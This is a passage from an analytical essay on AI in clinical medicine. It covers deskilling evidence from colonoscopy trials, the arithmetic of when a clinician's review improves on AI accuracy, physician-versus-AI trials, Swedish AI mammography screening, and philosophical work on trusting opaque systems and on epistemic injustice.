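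Graham McMahon, who heads the Accreditation Council for Continuing Medical Education (ACCME), was more hopeful in a second *JAMA* viewpoint two weeks later. According to ACCME's *When the Algorithm Teaches* (2026), he sees promise in guidance that doctors receive while making a decision about a patient, because it makes learning part of care. A doctor who asks how to dose apixaban in kidney disease, and reads the reason for the dosing rule, may well remember it better than if she had heard it in a lecture. McMahon also warns of automation bias and fluent answers that persuade doctors even when incomplete or wrong.

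Whether a doctor remembers a dosing rule may depend on whether she expects to need it. Nonalgorithmic describes a brain-imaging experiment at University College London in which 36 young adults looked at pictures and were told to remember them, forget them, or rely on a reminder that would come with a later test. A computer model trained to tell remembering from forgetting classified 76% of the reminder trials as forgetting. The researchers consider this a sensible use of limited memory. Remembering pictures for a short test is very different from medical training, but a doctor who remembers nothing of the dosing rule cannot notice when an answer contradicts it. Physicians early in their careers are among the heaviest users of OpenEvidence.

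Direct evidence about trainees is scarce and mixed. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who learned colonoscopy using AI detection with doctors who trained conventionally. The AI-trained doctors later scored better on quality measures when they worked independently. But the study included only six doctors, so one or two talented people could account for the difference.

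The less experienced doctors in Norway had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies when the trial began. They found more polyps while they used AI. Once it was removed, they did about as well as at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients, despite some 17 months of further practice. AI may have stopped them from improving, or they may have had little left to gain, since other research suggests that trainees' detection rates level off after about 300 colonoscopies. A group that trained without AI over the same months would have helped to settle this. Some of the doctors also did fewer than 20 colonoscopies in the last phase.

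According to Calafiore, an editorial published with the US veterans' study warned that AI could act as a crutch, hiding a trainee's weaknesses until the AI is taken away. Supervisors may have trouble noticing such weaknesses in other kinds of work too. For example, a supervisor who hears a well-organised case presentation may not know how much of the reasoning is the trainee's own. Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin write that many learners handle language models more easily than their supervisors do, and they propose a method of supervision for this situation.

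### Skills that may be worth losing

Patients do not necessarily suffer when doctors lose a skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter about the Polish study, describes "skill reallocation", in which clinicians practise a task less because a tool does it reliably, and turn their attention elsewhere. A doctor who no longer has to watch every frame for polyps could take more care to bring the whole bowel wall into view, including the parts hidden behind folds. The letter compares AI with calculators and autopilot. In their reply, the Polish researchers cite aviation as evidence that automation weakened pilots' manual skills. Both can be true, since pilots could get worse at flying by hand while flying became safer overall.

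*Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) agrees that fears about calculators in schools proved unfounded, but reports concerns that comparing AI to calculators is imperfect because AI is moving into judgement, interpretation and communication, which are central to a clinician's expertise. Calculators are also almost never wrong, so their users don't need to be able to catch errors.

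If a doctor needs the skill only when the AI is unavailable, the trade-off is easy to calculate. Suppose she finds adenomas in 51% of patients without AI and 55% with it, roughly as in the veterans' study, and that using AI lowers her unaided rate to 45%, a fall as large as in Poland. Over all her colonoscopies, she finds more than if she had never used AI as long as

55f + 45(1 − f) > 51

where f is the share of colonoscopies with the AI running. This is true whenever f is above 60%. If the software fails one day in a hundred, the lost skill hardly matters.

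But the 55% comes from doctors who mostly learned without AI and may catch some of what it misses. In the veterans' study, the devices did not increase detection of sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also turn into cancer. A generation of doctors who look mainly where the software puts a mark might find fewer of these lesions, and the adenoma detection rate would not show this because it usually excludes them. In another letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worry that trainees in particular may never learn to search visually in the systematic way a good endoscopist does.

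Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals separately measure performance with and without AI, and schedule "AI-off practice" in routine work or simulation. In routine work, some patients would get an examination with a lower detection rate so that their doctor can practise without AI. Simulation avoids this, but it maintains doctors' skills only if what they practise on a simulator carries over to patients.

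A randomised trial could show whether trainees need the skill. One group would train with AI and the other without it, and both would then take the same tests in three conditions: alone, with a working AI, and with an AI that makes realistic mistakes. If the AI-trained group did worse only when working alone, hospitals could treat the skill as a backup and decide how much backup they need. If that group also caught fewer of the AI's mistakes, the skill helps make the AI safe to use. If neither group caught many, hospitals might instead question why doctors review the AI at all. For experienced doctors, the trial would need some centres that never receive AI, and repeated tests in the weeks after the others switch it off. A slow recovery would suggest that doctors had lost the skill, rather than just fallen into a habit of relying on the AI that they could drop quickly.

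None of the colonoscopy studies measured whether patients later developed cancer, which matters more than the number of adenomas found. According to Calafiore, a large randomised trial now under way in Europe should show how AI detection affects colorectal cancer and deaths from it.

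## Whether a clinician's review improves on the AI alone

A clinician who reviews an AI's output can reject correct advice as well as wrong advice, so her review raises accuracy only if she fixes more mistakes than she introduces.

### How good the reviewer has to be

Suppose the AI is right with probability a. The clinician wrongly overrides right advice at rate f, and replaces wrong advice with the right answer at rate d. Their joint accuracy is

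a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d

If an AI is right 90% of the time, and a clinician overrides 5% of its right answers and corrects 30% of its wrong ones, their joint accuracy is 88.5%, slightly worse than the AI alone. In 1,000 cases, she would override 45 of the 900 right answers and correct 30 of the 100 wrong ones.

Review breaks even when the two numbers match, which means that

d = af / (1 − a)

The threshold here is 45%. It rises quickly as the AI improves, because the clinician has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers that she could change to wrong ones.

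| How often the AI is right | Errors she must correct if she overrides 5% of right advice | Errors she must correct if she overrides 1% of right advice |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 4% |
| 90% | 45% | 9% |
| 95% | 95% | 19% |
| 99% | Impossible | 99% |

The same clinicians can therefore improve one AI's accuracy and reduce another's. In Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, clinicians rejected 50% of wrong recommendations and 16% of right ones. The AI was right 48% of the time, and the clinicians' decisions raised that to 66%. If they rejected recommendations at the same rates from an AI that is right 90% of the time, they would lower its accuracy to about 80%. They would probably override that AI less often, which lowers f, but also catch fewer of its errors, which lowers d.

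The formula weights all errors equally. In the example with 45 spoiled answers and 30 repaired ones, review still benefits patients if the errors the clinician removes are, on average, more than 1.5 times as harmful as those she adds. That is quite possible if she stops dangerous doses and her own mistakes are mostly unnecessary blood tests.

### Trials that include the AI alone

In a 2024 randomised trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, physicians diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. Access to the model did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning (recounted in Bokov, Panin and colleagues, *AI Consilium*, 2026). GPT-4 alone did far better than the physicians who used it. The model is long out of date, but the result surprised people who had assumed that a doctor with a computer would do better than either alone.

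Goh's group then studied decisions about treatment and further tests in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025). They randomised 92 physicians to use either GPT-4 plus ordinary references or ordinary references alone. The five cases came from real patients, and the physicians received the information in stages.

Wu and colleagues' experiment with 101 general physicians used newer models, as did *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), a Google study. In the Google study, nine primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 written cases, one physician per case. They then saw a plan from Gemini 3 Flash and could revise their own. The score is the share of plans that followed BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians.

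| Trial | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 (diagnosis) | Not significantly different from those with AI | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025 (management) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Wu and colleagues (specialist questions) | Lowest | Modestly higher | Many systems higher still |
| Bergamaschi and colleagues (care plans) | 50.5% | 70.0% | 71.6% to 83.1%, on a larger set of similar cases |

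(The figures for 2024 are medians from epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026).)

AI helped physicians in three of the four trials, but physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in any of them. Everett and colleagues' trial, which tested whether the AI or the physician should answer first, had the same result. The editorial *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) argues that such results contradict the "fundamental theorem" of medical informatics, which holds that a person and a computer together will outperform either alone.

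The management trial is weaker evidence on this point than its size suggests. GPT-4 answered each of the five cases five times, so its score rests on 25 answers. The confidence interval for the difference between physicians using GPT-4 and GPT-4 alone runs from 9.0 points in the model's favour to 7.2 points in the physicians' favour. The graders also didn't penalise wrong answers, so a physician gained no points by deleting a bad suggestion, although catching bad suggestions is the main reason to have a physician review the AI's answers.

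The comparison in the last row of the table is rough. Gemini models without web search scored 71.6% to 83.1% on 3,200 cases, and the physicians' 200 cases came from the same pool in the same proportions. Gemini models also wrote the cases and graded the plans, and Bergamaschi and colleagues acknowledge that their grading penalises omissions more than unnecessary tests. This favours a language model, which can easily list every test in the textbook, over a busy doctor who writes a short plan.

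Physicians in that study used Gemini's advice selectively. After they saw its plan, 25.5% of their own plans moved to a better grade and 3.0% to a worse one. One physician rejected a recommendation to start the thyroid hormone levothyroxine before a confirmatory test.

Much of the shortfall in these trials comes from good advice that physicians do not use. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who started with a wrong diagnosis corrected it after AI advice in only 35.4% to 47.2% of cases, depending on the physician. The AI may also have been wrong in some of the remaining cases. Wu and colleagues calculated that if physicians had added every suggestion GPT-5.4 gave them to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and GPT-5.4 as they had used it. So the physicians knew things that were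 missing from the model's suggestions, but they lost part of that advantage through the way they worked with it.

These trials may apply only partly to review, because most of the physicians wrote their own plans with an AI at hand and lost points for every good suggestion they did not copy into them. A clinician who edits an AI's finished draft keeps its suggestions unless she removes them, so she would probably lose fewer good ones and keep more bad ones.

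Whether a clinician's review improves on the AI alone can also depend on what is measured. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), experts marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Experts with AI help typically did not beat the AI alone at marking individual awakenings. But those who used an AI with visible reasoning as a final quality check often did better than the AI alone on the total counts that matter clinically.

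### The argument that review will make care worse

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a *JAMA* essay from August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla base a forecast on findings like these. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some, and perhaps many, medical workflows by 2030, and they argue that physicians will then make care worse by supervising it.

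Their first premise is that AI already rivals or beats physicians at five tasks: getting information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines, and managing chronic disease. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists some of the evidence. OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of 302 of those cases. In a small 2023 trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under usual care. In a later result, reported in Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026), Microsoft's system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases.

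The second premise is that once AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is better than the two together. The essay bases this on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Adding a person improved results when people were better than the AI at the task, and worsened them when the AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that physicians with AI did not outperform the AI alone.

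Finally, Emanuel and colleagues expect the gap to widen, because AI keeps improving while physicians who rely on it lose skill. They add that experts are especially prone to distrust algorithms. In *Ezekiel Emanuel*, an interview with Southwick (2026), Emanuel said that doctors who correct an AI that is right 99.9% of the time are more likely to add errors than to find them. The formula supports his claim, since even a doctor who caught every error would do net harm if she wrongly overrode more than about one right answer in a thousand.

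The first premise is well supported for written cases. The second describes what has usually happened when people receive advice and then decide. The 52-study review supports only the milder claim that physicians add nothing, not that they make results worse. The third premise is the weakest, because the colonoscopy studies conflict on whether doctors lose skill at all.

A person who is less accurate than an AI can still improve on its results. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares the usual arrangement, in which a person receives AI advice, with one in which a person and an AI judge a case separately and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. Separate judgement worked better than advice with explanations, except when the people were no more accurate than a coin flip. According to the paper, advice falls short because people cannot tell right advice from wrong well enough and rely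 on it too little overall.

Arithmetic shows why separate judgements can help. Suppose a question has a yes or no answer, the AI is right 90% of the time, each of two clinicians is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The tie-breaker arrangement is then right 92.8% of the time and needs the second clinician in 26% of cases. If each clinician is right less than 75% of the time, the AI alone does better. In practice, a case that is hard for one reader is often hard for all of them, so the gain would be smaller.

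Software can also combine the AI's assessment with a clinician's. *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* used a formula that gave equal weight to the AI's probability and a senior clinician's confidence. The combination was right on 98.1% of an external set of scans, compared with 96.8% for the senior clinicians alone. The AI alone averaged 97% across the datasets. These differences are small, and the sample had only 100 cases.

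The reviewer can also be another AI. Wu and colleagues had language models revise one another's advice, which improved the advice when a strong model went last. A model that reviewed another company's output did 2.6 points better than one that reviewed its own. Anyone who wants to justify a clinician's review on accuracy alone now has to compare it with review by a second AI as well as with no review.

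Two of the essay's four authors have money at stake. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and his father Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and in OpenAI. The oncologist Vinay Prasad, who finds the forecast plausible, replies that most *JAMA* essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. His reply criticises *JAMA* more than it defends the essay. The Khoslas' interests also match the forecast slightly less closely than they seem to, since doctors supervise the AI at Curai, as Vinod Khosla notes in *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*.

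According to epocrates, the essay dismisses a meta-analysis of 83 studies, which found no clear advantage for AI, on the grounds that 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet the essay's starkest comparison of AI alone with AI-assisted physicians, 92% against 76%, also comes from an older model, GPT-4. Relying on GPT-4 is partly defensible, because a newer model should also outperform physicians where an older one did. But the margin might differ, because the physicians would be using the newer model too.

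### What written cases leave out

John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, told Axios that physicians have to be in the loop, and asked who would want a language model to treat their chest pain (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). He was appealing to what patients want, while other critics challenged the evidence.

The cardiologist Eric Topol objected that the studies were not of real-world medicine, so the claim remains unproven. Emanuel largely agreed when Southwick interviewed him. He said only a few studies had taken place in real clinics, which he blamed on a lack of rules about regulation, liability and payment.

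Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, argues that the studies also measure the wrong thing. Research on quality improvement has repeatedly found that better performance on a measurable step, such as following a guideline, need not mean better health. He points to a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, in which AI support improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not significantly reduce treatment failure within 14 days. The trial compared clinicians with and without AI, so it cannot show whether AI alone would have done better or worse. But it shows that better scores in the table above may not mean healthier patients, an objection that applies equally to studies that favour physicians.

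The objection most relevant to review is that, in the studies where models perform best, someone has already assembled, checked and edited the case, as a reader's comment under Prasad's reply points out. A physician who reviews such a case can correct only the reasoning, which is what the model does best. Emanuel and his co-authors compare medicine with chess, where by 2017 computers alone had overtaken the best teams of people and computers, as Medical Economics recounts. But a chess program starts with the complete and correct position, whereas in medicine someone has to check facts such as the patient's weight.

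Some of what a doctor knows is never written in the patient's record, so an AI that works from text cannot recover it. The New York Times' *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question* quotes a Dr. Schwamm on a colleague who reads subtle signs that are "almost never written down".

Written cases can therefore make review look worse than it is. In an invented example, an AI correctly answers 950 of 1,000 written cases in which every stated fact is true. A clinician who overrides 4% of the right answers and corrects 20% of the wrong ones loses 38 correct answers and gains 10, so accuracy falls from 95.0% to 92.2%. Now suppose that in practice the records for 50 of those 950 cases contain an error, such as an old weight or an omitted stomach bleed, and the AI gets them wrong, leaving 900 right. The same clinician loses 36 and again gains 10, but because the patient is in front of her, she also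 notices 40 of the 50 record errors and corrects the answers. Accuracy rises from 90.0% to 91.4%.

This depends on her having information that the AI lacks. A doctor who approves recommendations from the same summary the AI used would catch few of those 40 errors. Part of the advantage could disappear if the AI asked the patient about bleeding or got the patient's weight from a connected scale. So far, models have done less well at gathering information from patients than at written cases. A prospective study in ordinary outpatient care, which Bergamaschi and colleagues cite, found that physicians' plans were more practical and more cost-effective than a conversational AI's.

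### Breast screening in Sweden

The largest body of evidence from real care concerns mammograms. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results of a Swedish trial that randomised nearly 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, the standard practice in Sweden. In the other, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores, two read those with high scores, and the AI marked suspicious areas for them.

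| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% (95% confidence interval 76.4 to 84.2) | 73.8% (68.9 to 78.3) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, but the difference could be due to chance (confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more). Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, after a mammogram that seemed normal. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

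The gain in sensitivity is real but hard to interpret. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports detection rates of 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Screening with AI therefore found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening round, when they might have been harder to treat, and some might never have caused harm. Two years of follow-up is not enough to distinguish these cases.

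This is much better evidence than a set of written cases, and it shows that radiologists working with AI can beat radiologists working without it. It does not show how much the radiologists added to the AI. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, the AI group differed from the other group in three ways at once: software ranked the scans, software marked them, and about 90% of them had one reader instead of two. No group had its mammograms read by AI alone. The radiologists may have caught many cancers that the AI scored as low risk, or dismissed many that it had correctly marked, and nobody could tell which from the totals. Emanuel and colleagues in any case exempt radiology from their argument, epocrates reports, because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there.

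An earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to the missing comparison. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the study's radiologists judged the scans without seeing the AI's results. Compared with two radiologists, one radiologist plus the AI found 1.04 times as many cancers (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), and the AI alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04). These estimates suggest that adding a radiologist to the AI found about 6% more cancers, but the intervals overlap. A conference of radiologists also reviewed the scans that the AI flagged before any woman was recalled, so even "AI alone" included some human review.

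## Whether it is reasonable to rely on evidence one cannot check

A doctor who gets a bleeding risk of 4% from a model with hundreds of inputs has no scan to check it against, so she can only accept or ignore it. Long before AI, philosophers asked when it is reasonable to accept claims one cannot check, because people depend on human experts in much the same way.

### Why people trust experts

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his irregular heartbeat comes from early extra beats. Nobody has the time or training to collect the evidence for all such beliefs. Hardwig argues that a person can hold them rationally if she has good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons for them.

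A patient who trusts a cardiologist's diagnosis may know about the cardiologist's training and reputation but nothing about heart tracings. Her reasons for believing the diagnosis are then about the cardiologist rather than the diagnosis itself. Hardwig thinks that if she tried to make her own diagnosis instead, she would end up with a cruder and less reliable belief.

Experts depend on each other too. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took about 50 more. No author could have done the experiment alone, and many would not know how the team had arrived at a particular number in the paper. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things without having the evidence, or only the group as a whole knows them. The same conclusion applies to a large clinical trial.

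The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* asks why anyone should take a speaker's word when speakers can lie, make mistakes or express themselves badly. Hardwig accepts that a layperson can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, argues in bad faith or covers for colleagues. Trust is more reasonable when the expert is held accountable for mistakes and can explain her reasons to anyone who asks.

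AI output offers only some of these grounds for trust. Researchers can measure how often a tool is right. Judging its honesty mostly means judging the company behind it, which may earn money from advertising or publish only flattering test results. A language model will give reasons on request, but they may not reflect how it reached its answer. Hardwig also points out that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. If an answer correctly summarises a trial, the chain ends with the people who ran it. If the answer comes only from what the model learned in training, a doctor cannot tell where the chain ends or whether anyone there has the evidence.

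Hardwig tells laypeople to defer to experts, but a doctor is also an expert on whom others rely. Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that people who serve as experts should weigh the evidence for themselves. One possible reason is that several independent judgements can be more accurate together than a single shared tool. If three doctors are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If all three adopt the answer of a tool that is right 85% of the time, each doctor becomes more accurate, but the majority is right only 85% of the time. A patient who asks for a second opinion may gain little if both doctors used the same tool.

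### A tested record instead of an explanation

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it works, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. Evidence that the drugs worked was enough to justify prescribing them. The reliability view applies the same standard to AI, holding that a good record in tests can justify trusting a system even if nobody understands how it reaches its answers.

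In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend computational reliabilism. They argue that hospital staff can be justified in believing the chemotherapy dose an algorithm calculates if the algorithm is reliable. They take four signs of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations: developers have compared the output with known solutions and real measurements, researchers have checked that the results are not an artefact of how the model was built, such systems have a history of successes and failures, and experts have judged the system sound.

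Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations can replace such a record. If a second program explains a skin cancer algorithm by pointing to the size, shape and colour of a mole, the doctor needs a reason to believe that it describes the algorithm correctly. If the second program is also opaque, she is no better off. But even an incomplete explanation can expose a wrong input. If a system reports that it used a weight of 64 kg, the doctor can weigh the patient. Durán and Jongsma present their account as not requiring transparency, but later call it necessary, though not sufficient.

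A model's good record is a reason to trust it only for the task that researchers tested. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, and one model learned that asthma lowered the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have put these patients in danger.

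The researchers noticed the problem because that model consisted of rules they could read. A defender of the reliability view can reply that the model correctly predicted deaths under usual care, and that nobody had tested it for deciding who needed care. A proper test would have revealed the danger, but someone had to think of running it, which the readable rule made much easier.

### A patient unlike those in the tests

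A model for choosing anticoagulant doses could have an excellent record in 10,000 patients even if few of them were like the 72-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation. She has poor kidney function, a low body weight, a previous stomach bleed and a prescription for a drug that interacts with apixaban. If each of these characteristics occurs in one patient in ten, independently of the others, only about one of the 10,000 would have all four. Such problems often occur together, so the real number would be higher, but probably still small.

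Testing a model on a small group of patients cannot show that it is safe. If it made no errors in 20 patients like the one being treated, its true error rate for such patients could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would require about 300 such patients with no errors.

*The Allure of Simplicity* treats this as one of the main reasons to worry about opacity, which can make it harder to ensure that a model works beyond the data used to build it. It also mentions the harm to joint decisions by clinicians and machines. Hospitals differ as well as patients, and Durán and Jongsma note that IBM's Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital.

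The doctor has probably treated few such patients, but she knows that poor kidney function raises the level of apixaban in the blood, so she can reason about a patient whom no trial included. Such reasoning can mislead. Researchers once expected beta-carotene to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped a large trial early because those who took it with vitamin A had more lung cancer and more deaths. Knowing how a drug works therefore gives the doctor good reason to question the model's dose, but less reason to be confident in her own.

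### When a doctor cannot justify refusing

In *Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications*, Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven (2025) focus on life-critical care. They argue that a clinician's dependence on machine learning becomes harmful when she has to follow an output because she cannot judge it on the spot and so could not justify the risk of ignoring it.

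Suppose an AI system warns that a patient is developing sepsis. The doctor at the bedside doubts it, but she cannot examine how the system reached its warning, and the laboratory will take hours to rule out an infection. If she withholds antibiotics and the patient dies, she will find it hard to defend her decision, so she gives the antibiotics despite her doubts. She is still responsible for the treatment, but her judgement no longer affects it, and the patient loses the protection of an independent assessment. If the warning is false, the patient also gets unnecessary drugs.

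A defender of the reliability view would answer that if the system's warnings are more accurate than the doctor's judgement, most patients would want her to follow them. Doctors already act on blood tests that they could not carry out or fully explain. But when a potassium result does not fit the patient, the doctor can challenge it without understanding how the machine works. She can send another sample and often has an answer within the hour.

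Pozzi and colleagues look for a remedy in the design of the clinician's digital workplace. For sepsis warnings, a hospital could provide a rapid second test, or let doctors record their reasons and reassess the patient an hour later where a short delay is safe. These measures matter most when the doctor knows something relevant that the system did not take into account, because she then has a reason to disagree but no way to show that it outweighs the warning.

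### What a disagreement can teach

If a dermatologist disagrees with a colleague about a skin lesion, each can point to the features that persuaded them, and one may change the other's mind. Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens argued in 2020 that an opaque algorithm gives a clinician few such reasons to consider. In their example, which Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma discuss in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (2026), a dermatologist and an algorithm reach different diagnoses with similar confidence, and the dermatologist can't tell how much weight to give the algorithm's answer. Grote and Berens thought deferring to the algorithm could seem reasonable, because it had probably learned from the opinions of several experts.

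A record of how often the algorithm is right at each level of confidence would help her even without an explanation. Suppose that only two diagnoses are possible, that both are equally common, and that the dermatologist and the algorithm judge independently. Each is 80% confident in a different diagnosis. If both confidence levels are accurate, each diagnosis has a 50% chance of being right, and a biopsy makes sense. If the algorithm is right only 60% of the time when it reports 80%, the chance that she is right is

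(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 73%

This tells her how seriously to take the disagreement, but not which feature of the lesion she may have misread.

Pozzi and colleagues consider three general rules for when a clinician and an AI disagree: defer to the AI, overrule it, or ask a second doctor. They test these rules on an invented 75-year-old patient with kidney disease, a history of bleeding from the gut and a small clot in a minor artery of the lung. The AI recommends a full dose of anticoagulant, but Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, would rather give none and monitor the patient closely. Guidelines allow either choice.

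If Dr Parker simply defers to the AI, she disregards what the patient has told her about bad experiences with anticoagulants, but if she overrules it, she loses whatever it could have added. Consulting a second doctor would take time, and that doctor might prefer yet another treatment. Asking for a second opinion only after a disagreement would also miss cases where Dr Parker and the AI make the same mistake, and their agreement would make her more confident in it. This is a particular risk with language models, which tend to move towards a diagnosis that the doctor has already mentioned.

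Pozzi and colleagues argue that the right response to a disagreement depends on its source. The last column of the table below lists a suggested response to each kind of disagreement.

| What they disagree about | In Dr Parker's case | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Which evidence to use | The AI relies mainly on the scan, while Dr Parker has also met the patient | Giving the AI the missing information and asking again |
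| How much each piece of evidence should count | The earlier bleeding may count for more in Dr Parker's judgement | Looking for data on similar patients |
| Which outcome matters most | The AI's advice guards against another clot, and Dr Parker's against a bleed | Asking the patient |

After seeing the AI's advice, Dr Parker might settle on a short course of anticoagulant. Pozzi and colleagues see this as a benefit of the disagreement, and it may be. But a compromise between two treatments is not automatically safer than either. A short course could cause a bleed and still leave the patient unprotected afterwards, so it needs its own evidence.

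The paper rejects a single standard procedure for all disagreements. This is reasonable because disagreements vary so much, but it leaves clinicians with little guidance. Pozzi and colleagues make a similar criticism of existing guidelines, which let clinicians overrule AI "when necessary" without specifying when that is.

### Which reasoning should stay with clinicians

Another approach is to divide the work in advance. *From clinical decision support to clinical reasoning support systems* assigns the software statistical reasoning and the search for patterns in complex data. Clinicians interpret the results, combine them with everything else they know and apply them to the patient. They thereby form what the paper calls a coherent "picture of the patient", from which they draw conclusions that they can explain and take responsibility for. The system should show which factors led to its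 advice, so that the clinician can judge whether those factors are medically plausible and apply to this patient.

In Dr Parker's case, the AI would estimate the risks of another clot and of a bleed, and she would decide what those risks mean for a patient who is afraid of bleeding. The better reasons for leaving this judgement to clinicians are that they can learn things from the patient that nobody has recorded, and that someone has to answer for the decision. The idea that software cannot combine different kinds of information is a weaker reason, because language models already do this well in written cases.

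### Whether AI makes patients and clinicians less credible

An AI system can also affect whose word counts as evidence. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term epistemic injustice for a wrong done to someone as a knower. In one form, testimonial injustice, prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. In another, hermeneutical injustice, a group has too little say in shaping the concepts people use to understand its experiences.

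Pozzi (2023), in *Automated opioid risk scores*, applies the second idea to software that US clinicians use to predict whether patients will misuse opioids. *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning* applies the first idea to the same software, arguing that people treat the scores as signs of whether a patient is trustworthy. A patient in severe pain with a high score may therefore find that her doctor does not believe her. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, extend the argument to clinicians, who may also find that a system leaves no room for what they know, and add that this may make care worse.

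Others share this concern. *Why care resists coding* argues that medical AI processes a patient's history as data points and misses its context and meaning. In *Cautious optimism*, epistemic injustice was a major concern among members of the public, though this finding does not show how often it happens.

In *Privilege Under Review*, Hummel (2026) argues that critics too often assume injustice without demonstrating it. To establish testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense, they would have to show that prejudice caused the listener's disbelief. A doctor who dismisses a patient's account because she trusts a computer too much is making a mistake, but the cause is automation bias, not prejudice. Critics would also have to show that the speaker had relevant knowledge. A pilot does passengers no injustice by ignoring their advice on how to fly, even though they care a great deal about a safe flight.

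Evidence can justify giving a patient's word less weight. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients misuse opioids, and that a score flags 40 of them along with 95 of the other 950. About 30% of flagged patients misuse opioids, compared with 5% of all patients. A doctor has reason to ask a flagged patient more questions, but if she disbelieves all of them, she will be wrong about roughly 70% of them. If the score gives twice as many false alarms for patients with disabilities, and the other figures stay the same, only 17% of those it flags misuse opioids, so the doctor should give the flag less weight for these patients.

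Something like this may be happening with NarxCare, a widely used program of this kind. In a study that Hummel cites, patients wrongly flagged by one of NarxCare's measures were more likely to report disability, poor health and severe pain. Hummel concludes that NarxCare causes epistemic injustice, because clinicians in effect have to use it and it discredits people who know more than it can show. This is a plausible criticism of the software, but it doesn't quite meet Hummel's own standard, because an inaccurate score does not prove that anyone acted from prejudice.

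An experiment could come closer to showing whether prejudice makes doctors resist evidence. Researchers could give doctors identical accounts of pain from patients of different backgrounds, with high or low scores, and then tell them the scores were worthless. Doctors who still disbelieved patients with high scores would be resisting evidence. If they did so mainly with patients from certain groups, prejudice would be a likely explanation.

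Hummel acknowledges that a demand for evidence can itself be unjust if it excludes what only patients can report. People with fibromyalgia have lasting pain that standard tests do not explain, so a study that counted only test results would miss what matters most to them. Hummel also notes that accurate AI could support patients whom doctors wrongly disbelieve.

### Disagreements that more evidence would not settle

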